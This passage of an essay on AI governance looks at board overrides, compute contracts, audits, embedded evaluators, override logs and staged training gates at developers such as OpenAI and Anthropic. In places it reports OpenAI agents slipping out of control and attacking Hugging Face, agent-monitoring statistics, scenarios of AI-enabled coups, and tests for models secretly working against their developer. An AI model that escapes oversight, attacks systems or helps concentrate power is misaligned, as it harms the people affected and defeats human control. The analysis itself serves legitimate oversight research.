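A third reply is that founders may serve the public better than investors would. Anthropic's draft prospectus gives this some support, warning that the company's structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times reported. Such decisions would be harder to make if investors had full control. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly.

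According to this reply, people should accept founders they had no part in choosing if those founders make good decisions. But outsiders see few of the decisions and cannot remove the founders if the results turn bad. Founders also compare well with investors only if they would accept a serious loss for the public's sake, and Anthropic's founders have not yet had to accept anything close to that.

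In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have a built-in conflict, because each raises billions from investors who want profit and then lets the people in charge of its purpose decide how much profit to sacrifice. They call these people "self-appointed mission guardians". They found only one precedent, the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board sued its owner, Unilever, in 2022 for selling the brand's business in Israel.

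Investors can override such guardians more easily at some companies than at others. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and governance risks*, Fried and Reiter think leaving investors a way to override insulated directors protects them from severe harm but may make the directors less effective on safety. Overseers who are fully accountable to investors therefore cannot be fully free to refuse them.

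### Overseers who never refuse

An overseer that has never refused anything can still make a company's decisions look legitimate. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen made this complaint when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" and saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest" on the overlapping boards in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

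Weissman overstated his case. The nonprofit's directors did try to impose their values in 2023, but lost. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, has since testified that the committee twice requested a delay to a model. The overlap between the boards has also shrunk a little. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Stokel-Walker.

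Bell's complaint still holds for most of the directors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that when the same people sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

### How commitments raise the bar for a refusal

Overrides and bypasses can also make later decisions harder to stop, and compute contracts are the simplest example. Suppose Larkfield expects its $10 billion contract to support a model that earns $12 billion after all other costs. Before it signs, the project is worth $2 billion to the company. A reviewer who shows that the model would probably cause Larkfield more than $2 billion of damage gives the company a financial reason not to sign.

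After Larkfield signs, it owes the $10 billion whether or not it goes ahead. Stopping the model then means losing $12 billion of earnings, less whatever Larkfield can earn by using the chips for something else. If other uses would bring in $5 billion, the reviewer has to show more than $7 billion of damage to stop the model, up from $2 billion before Larkfield signed, even though the danger is the same.

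This is also why bypassing an overseer at the contract stage matters, even though no model exists yet. An overseer who never saw the contract will later have to review the model under the higher bar.

The arithmetic assumes that managers care only about money, but real managers have sometimes behaved better. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release and paused training twice in 2026, despite its enormous commitments. No developer is publicly known to have overridden a safety reviewer's refusal because of what it owed a supplier. Compute contracts have clearly raised the cost of stopping, but the claim that they will lead companies to override safety reviews is still a prediction.

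### How exceptions become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can gradually get used to danger. In 1981, after the second flight of NASA's space shuttle, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any erosion. The engineers analysed the damage, decided the safety margin was large enough, and accepted the erosion.

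When erosion occurred again on later flights, they had a precedent for accepting it. Each safe return seemed to confirm that some damage was acceptable, and they came to accept more of it. On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

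Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Reviewers had approved each step, and each approval made the next one easier. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, so a search for rule-breakers would have missed the problem.

OpenAI's test in the summer of 2026 looks similar in some ways. Staff twice continued it after warning signs. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, staff had many chances to get used to losing control.

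The comparison has limits. NASA's standards slipped over several years, while OpenAI's two decisions were about ten days apart. OpenAI also made its rules stricter after the attack, so exceptions do not always lead to more exceptions. But NASA tightened its rules after Challenger too, and it still lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Investigators found that NASA had come to accept damage from falling foam in much the same way.

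Normalisation is therefore a well-documented danger in spaceflight and a plausible one in AI. Outsiders could test for it if developers recorded every exception to their safety rules and the reason for it. If staff increasingly justified exceptions by citing earlier ones that had turned out well, an overseer would know that the standard was weakening.

### A few people with the most capable systems

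Overrides can also concentrate power. When Mark Zuckerberg dismisses a director's objection, he overrides one of the few people who could have slowed him down. If Meta also has some of the world's most capable AI, the effects may reach well beyond the company.

The market for AI models is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language model use that businesses paid for through software connections. The main risk the paper draws from this figure is that a failure at one of the three could spread to many customers at once. This concentration also means that a few boards oversee systems on which many others depend, although a large market share does not give a company political power.

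Researchers predict much more serious effects. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which studies internal deployment, describes two routes by which a developer could gain power over a government:

- Officials come to rely on the company's systems for important work, and influence gradually shifts to whoever runs them.
- A small group uses the systems deliberately to seize power.

A traditional coup needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. AI systems could do some of their work without refusing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made this argument at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who called control of superhuman AI by a few individuals "a blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy".

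*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could become a large one. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one a year ahead of the other. If their capability doubles every year, the leader always has twice as much as the follower. But suppose AI speeds up its own development, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes 12 months, the second six and the third three.

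| Months from now | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 6 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 times |
| 9 | 8 | 1.7 | 4.8 times |
| 10.5 | 16 | 1.8 | 8.7 times |

The follower in this example does nothing wrong and still falls far behind. In reality, shortages of chips or electricity would slow the leader at some point, and the follower could copy some of its discoveries. Nobody knows whether growth will speed up like this. If it does, overseers would have the most influence early, while the leader still had strong rivals and needed outside help.

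*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on risks including the centralisation of power. One participant imagined people handing over more and more decisions to tools from the top two AI companies, which would increase the owners' influence without anyone planning a coup. This seems likelier than a planned coup, since it requires only that customers keep choosing a useful product.

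*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated influence alone does not establish that a catastrophe will follow. A convincing account also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections and other corrections would fail. The paper adds that spreading powerful systems widely has its own dangers, because it may be harder to monitor how people use them.

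Employees' ability to correct a company's leadership could weaken. In the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, their threat to leave worked because the company could not function without them. Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A mass resignation at such a company would be far less of a threat to a chief executive who wanted to release a dangerous model.

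A threat by staff to quit would put less pressure on a board that dismissed its chief executive if AI agents did most of the company's work. OpenAI's directors might have held out in 2023 under those conditions, provided that they controlled the agents. In future disputes it could matter a great deal who has the technical authority to shut agents down or give them new instructions.

### Who approves the compute that AI agents use?

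Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

A monitoring system checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of the most serious cases each week, or one in 2,000 of those flagged.

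These checks concern what the agents do. Press accounts of Anthropic's figures do not mention who approves the compute the agents use. A likely arrangement is that research heads give each team a budget, employees start agents within it, and the agents decide which experiments to run. A person would then have approved the total budget but possibly none of the experiments.

If 30,000 agents each used $5 of compute an hour (an invented figure), they would use $150,000 an hour, or about $1.3 billion a year. Many boards would want to vote on a single contract of that size, but an agent's individual requests might cost a few dollars each and never reach anyone's spending limit. Thousands of small choices could therefore amount to a scaling decision that nobody reviewed, even if nobody intended to avoid a review.

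There is no public evidence that this has happened. The largest training runs need so many chips at once that somebody presumably has to reserve them. Anthropic says that Claude has not reached full autonomy in any research area the company measured. The gap is more likely to matter for medium-sized experiments, which may be too small for a manager to notice individually.

About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company considers these estimates conservative and sees compute as an imperfect measure of its effort, since some safety research relies more on people. The figures are useful because developers rarely reveal how they divide their compute, but they do not show whether a safety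 team asked for more and was refused.

Faster development makes supervision harder. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. The Decoder reported that human review of code was already a bottleneck there. A manager with a long queue of code to review can hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or let AI do more of the reviewing. The last option is usually the cheapest, but it leaves people with less direct knowledge of what they are approving.

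Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC that the company had been driving at 60 miles an hour, could now drive at 200, and might choose to drive at 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. He also promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment. Even at 90, Anthropic would be going 50% faster than before, and he did not say who could make it slow down further.

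Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could find out who approves the agents' compute. Without them, outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on the patchy information that companies choose to release, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes.

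### Official inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened the inquiry that summer. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that the commission is looking at possible unfair or deceptive acts, and that its investigations can lead to civil penalties.

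The FTC later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency reportedly also plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives. The day before the subpoenas became public, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

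Consumer protection law lets officials examine a developer's broken promises. If a company tells customers that it follows a safety framework and then ignores it, the FTC could argue that the company deceived them. But the commission would be acting after the promise was broken, and a company that openly weakens its framework before departing from it has not deceived anyone. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported that at the start of October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations.

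Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI in September over the attack on Hugging Face. A senator can publicly demand explanations but cannot stop a training run without new legislation.

### What the public thinks

In a poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. 55% thought slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, as El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported.

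Legitimacy depends partly on whether people recognise someone's right to decide, so these results are a problem for the companies. They are weaker evidence about overrides, because none of the reported questions were about boards, trusts or safety committees, and respondents may have been thinking about jobs or the summer's hacking incidents. The share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a change that small could be due to chance in a sample of 1,277 people.

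About eight in ten Americans want the government to make sure AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But in May, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. Moving the power to refuse from a company's board to a public agency would give it to people who answer to voters, but many voters would doubt from the start that the agency would use it.

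## What would make oversight harder to override?

Overseers at AI developers have failed for different reasons, and each failure needs a different remedy. OpenAI's directors received false information in 2022 and gave way to staff and investors in 2023. Safety reviewers usually see a model only after the company has signed contracts for the compute. A board could adopt some remedies within weeks, while others need the agreement of shareholders, suppliers or legislators.

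### Internal audit and channels for staff

Part-time directors depend on executives for news about safety, and executives may tell them only what they want to hear. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes an internal audit team that would check how well the company manages its risks and report directly to the board. Executives would still tell the directors how dangerous a model was, and the head of audit would tell them how far to trust that account. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company followed its safety framework.

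Such teams are standard at listed companies, but Schuett found no sign of one at any leading AI developer. The signatories of the White House Accord have since agreed to form a similar team by the end of 2026.

Internal audit mainly guards against false or missing information. An auditor with access to the Deployment Safety Board's records could have corrected what Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors in 2022 about that board's approvals for GPT-4. Schuett finds it harder to say what, if anything, an audit team would have changed about Altman's dismissal a year later.

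A board can set up a team of auditors by itself. Twenty auditors at $500,000 each (invented figures) would cost $10 million a year, which is very little for a company that signs $10 billion contracts. Delay is a bigger drawback. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors could have delayed the release by further weeks or months if they had found flaws in that work.

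*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. Governance audits, which cover release gates and override controls, are the cheapest. They also cause less friction and stay valid for longer than model audits, which need scarce specialists and go out of date as people find new ways round the model's safeguards. But a governance audit can only establish that the right people made a decision, and they may still have released a dangerous model.

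Managers can also compromise auditors' independence by controlling their pay, promotions and budget. A committee of independent directors could control all three instead, though this would achieve little at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can replace the directors. Qualified auditors are also hard to find because few people know both auditing and AI.

Staff often know about a problem before any auditor does. Tasha McCauley learned of the GPT-4 test in India because an employee took her aside after a board meeting. Schuett suggests that employees could report such problems to auditors who are independent of management but work inside the company, so that no one would have to take secrets outside. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous reporting channel, and forbids retaliation against them. A channel costs little to run, but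 it fails if employees don't trust it or if the directors who receive the reports side with management.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators risk less than employees do by writing a critical report, but developers have usually given them less information. METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to publish its findings. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that nobody should call that work an audit.

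In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give evaluators employee-level access at Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic acted first. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies.

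METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

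By early November METR had published reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It had reviewed earlier Risk Reports without this access, so these reviews alone do not show that the new arrangement works.

Six people also have a great deal to read, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face for METR's report had the same problem. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

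Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The company admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank regulator can order a bank to stop a practice, whereas METR can only write about it. Anthropic also picks its evaluators, while a bank has no say in who examines it.

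Even regulators with legal powers sometimes fail to use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November, on much tighter terms.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
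| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can talk to |
| Goodfire | Studying what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only, at first |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |

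OpenAI gives the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read staff messages on Slack, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI often approves the teams' individual members.

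Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but a tip like the one McCauley received might still never reach the public in a usable form.

Outside evaluators also add a security risk. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-level access would be a more valuable target.

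### Protecting reviewers from dismissal

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it signed those agreements. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

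OpenAI replied that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were "not about raising safety concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The three dismissed researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and other bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported.

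OpenAI may have had good reasons that it could not share. The three were researchers, so OpenAI was not removing its overseers. But their former colleagues now have to guess what they can safely tell an outside evaluator, and cautious people will tell it less.

American securities law requires a listed company that dismisses its financial auditor to announce this within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. The auditor must then state in writing whether it agrees with that account. A developer could adopt a similar procedure for safety reviewers by giving its safety committee written reasons before a dismissal became final, and publishing both sides' statements. It could still suspend a suspected leaker's access immediately while the committee considered the case. The drawbacks would be some loss of privacy and more disputes with departing staff.

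Members of a safety committee need stronger protection, such as fixed terms that only an independent body can end, and only for misconduct. The OpenAI Foundation could agree to this for its own committee. At Meta, Zuckerberg would have to give up some of his power, which he has little reason to do. But secure terms also make it harder to remove an incompetent member.

Tenure would not have protected OpenAI's board in 2023, because the pressure came from staff and investors who had no power to remove the directors. Managers can also keep a reviewer in place but cut the testing budget, so job security does little without guaranteed staff and compute.

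### A log of overrides

A company could also record every override and report it to an outside authority within, say, 72 hours. Each entry would name the reviewer who objected and the person who overrode the objection, and give both people's reasons. The log is meant to expose a gradual slide like the one Vaughan found at NASA. A single entry might look harmless, but an official who received 15 in a year would have grounds to ask questions.

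For OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware would be natural recipients of the reports. Not For Private Gain points out that these attorneys general secured commitments on the same kinds of decisions that OpenAI's employees made around the July attack, such as how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume testing. California could have other developers report to its Office of Emergency Services, which already receives summaries of catastrophic risks. Any board could send reports voluntarily, but only a law would make a reluctant company do so.

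Writing the entries would take a few hours. Lawyers would dislike them because they could become evidence in a lawsuit, and managers might respond by pressing reviewers not to refuse anything formally. Disagreements would then move to unrecorded conversations.

The log would also omit most bypasses, because reviewers are usually bypassed by not being asked, which leaves no refusal to record. One remedy is to require the company's chief executive and the chair of its safety committee to file separate lists of reviews that the company skipped or shortened. The authority could then ask about any differences between the lists. Even these lists would not have included OpenAI's decision on 27 June 2026 to let its hacking test continue, because the responders themselves advised that they did not need to stop it.

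### Safety review before the contract

These reforms do little to make the safety review happen earlier. A board could do that by refusing to vote on a large compute contract until its safety committee had commented on it. Management would tell the committee what the most capable model it expected to train with the compute was, what safeguards that model would need and when they would be ready. The committee would also review the exit terms, because every later review would be weaker if the company could not leave the contract.

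The board could adopt this rule without anyone else's agreement. It might add a few weeks to a negotiation, and a supplier with scarce chips might sell them to a rival in the meantime. The bigger weakness is that the committee would have no model to test. It could approve a vague plan, and managers could later cite that approval when the model turned out to be more dangerous than expected. The committee should therefore approve only the purchase and decide on training separately.

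### A $10 billion run in four stages

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, plans a ten-month training run that costs $1 billion a month. Its board releases the money in four stages of $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion and $4 billion, with a test before each. The supplier lets Larkfield cancel the unused part for a 10% fee. The finished model would earn $12 billion after all other costs.

| Gate | Test | Already spent | Recoverable after a refusal | Damage that would justify stopping | Who can waive the gate |
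| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, before the start | Complete safeguards plan, secure site | $0 | $10.0bn | $2.0bn | Two-thirds of the board |
| 2, after month 1 | Small trial models stay below agreed danger levels | $1bn | $8.1bn | $3.9bn | Two-thirds of the board |
| 3, after month 3 | Monitors catch the partly trained model in staged escape attempts | $3bn | $6.3bn | $5.7bn | The board, if the safety committee agrees |
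| 4, after month 6 | Outside evaluators repeat the tests with their own methods | $6bn | $3.6bn | $8.4bn | The board, if the safety committee agrees |

At gate 3, Larkfield has $7 billion left and could recover $6.3 billion of it by stopping, after a fee of $0.7 billion. It would give up a model worth $12 billion, so stopping makes financial sense only if the model would otherwise cause Larkfield more than $5.7 billion of damage.

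The chief executive cannot waive any of the gates, and every waiver goes into the override log. Managers might still try to pay the supplier without permission. To prevent that, Larkfield could place the money with a bank that releases the payment for each stage only when it receives the safety committee's signature or proof of a valid waiver.

If the chips stood idle for ten days of testing at each of the last three gates, the run would cost an extra $1 billion. Larkfield could keep training during the tests, but it would then spend about $330 million before getting each result. The supplier also has to agree to the exit, and it might want a much higher fee because it would have to find another customer at short notice. Most of Anthropic's large commitments have no such exit.

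Refusing becomes harder at each gate. To justify a refusal at gate 4, a reviewer has to point to more than four times as much damage as at gate 1. This is a reason to hold the strictest tests early, but early tests reveal the least because the model has not yet learned to do anything dangerous. Staging can reduce this conflict but not remove it. The directors should also set the pass marks before each stage begins, or managers will be tempted to lower them for a model that is about to fail.

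### Should governments approve large runs in advance?

A board that adopts these rules can later repeal them, but a licensing law would be harder to undo. Under the usual proposal, a developer would need a public authority's approval before starting any training run above a certain size. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he favoured creating an agency to license AI development above a certain scale of capability, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that September. Schuett argues that developers should not "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary, but does not specifically call for licences.

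The best argument for licensing is that it binds competitors at the same time, so Larkfield would no longer lose ground to its rival by waiting. Licensing also gives the decision to someone who earns nothing from the model. In the United States, licensing would need an act of Congress.

A compute threshold is a crude measure of danger. Suppose the law covers training runs above 10^27 operations, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After three years, developers could match today's largest licensed model with an eighth of the compute and no licence. The authority could lower the threshold every year, but it would then have to examine many more harmless runs. It could also use test results from earlier models as a second trigger for requiring a licence.

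Delay is easier to manage. A two-month review would cost Larkfield $2 billion if its chips stood idle throughout. But a data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer that applied during construction could get a decision before the chips arrived.

Regulatory capture is a more serious objection to licensing. Officials would depend on developers for information and perhaps for their next jobs. Large developers might favour a licence that smaller rivals could not afford. Politicians could also use licensing to punish companies they disliked, and the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 makes that worry hard to dismiss. Published standards, written reasons for decisions and a quick appeal to a court would help.

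Developers might also train abroad. They could not easily move existing data centres, and the US government controls exports of the most advanced chips, so it would have some say over where new data centres were built. A law could cover any model sold in the United States, wherever the developer trained it. Neither export controls nor such a law would stop a Chinese developer from training a model for its own market.

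### A regulator that can stop a project

A regulator can stop an expensive project close to completion. In November 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission halted safety-related construction at the Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio because of quality control problems. The plant was almost finished, and its owners had spent more than $1.5 billion. They eventually converted it to burn coal.

Before 1989, the commission gave owners a permit to build a plant and, years later, a separate licence to run it. Owners therefore risked a refusal after spending most of the money, much like Larkfield at gate 4. In 1989 the commission created a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction and lists the tests that the finished plant must pass. The Vogtle plant in Georgia received one in 2012, and its operators could not load fuel into the first new reactor until the commission confirmed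 in 2022 that it met the criteria.

AI developers could copy the idea of setting the tests before spending the money, but they know much less about what to test for. Nuclear engineers know what makes a reactor overheat, while AI researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is safe. A new reactor also poses little radiation danger until its operators load the fuel, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released them.

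A regulator with the power to stop projects can also delay or discourage them. The review for Vogtle's licence took almost four years, during which an AI developer might release several generations of models. American companies started building very few reactors in the three decades after 1979. Critics partly blame regulation, though high costs and weak demand for electricity also played a part.

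### When the regulator borrows the company's staff

A new AI authority would struggle to hire enough experts, so it would be tempted to let developers' employees do the testing. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, could refuse to certify an aircraft, but it authorised Boeing employees to make many of the safety findings on its behalf.

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing made a piece of flight control software called MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn how much it had changed. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later found a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

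The FAA had all the legal power it needed but lacked accurate information, so a licensing law for AI would not remove the need for internal audit or protected channels. An AI authority would also have a harder job than the FAA in one respect, because it would have to write its standards as it went, with advice from the companies it regulated, while the FAA could check an aircraft against detailed standards that engineers had built up over decades.

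In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each employee whom manufacturers choose to help certify aircraft on its behalf, and barred manufacturers from interfering with those employees. An AI authority that relied on developers' testers could ask for the same approval power and ban on interference, along with the right to talk to the testers without a manager present.
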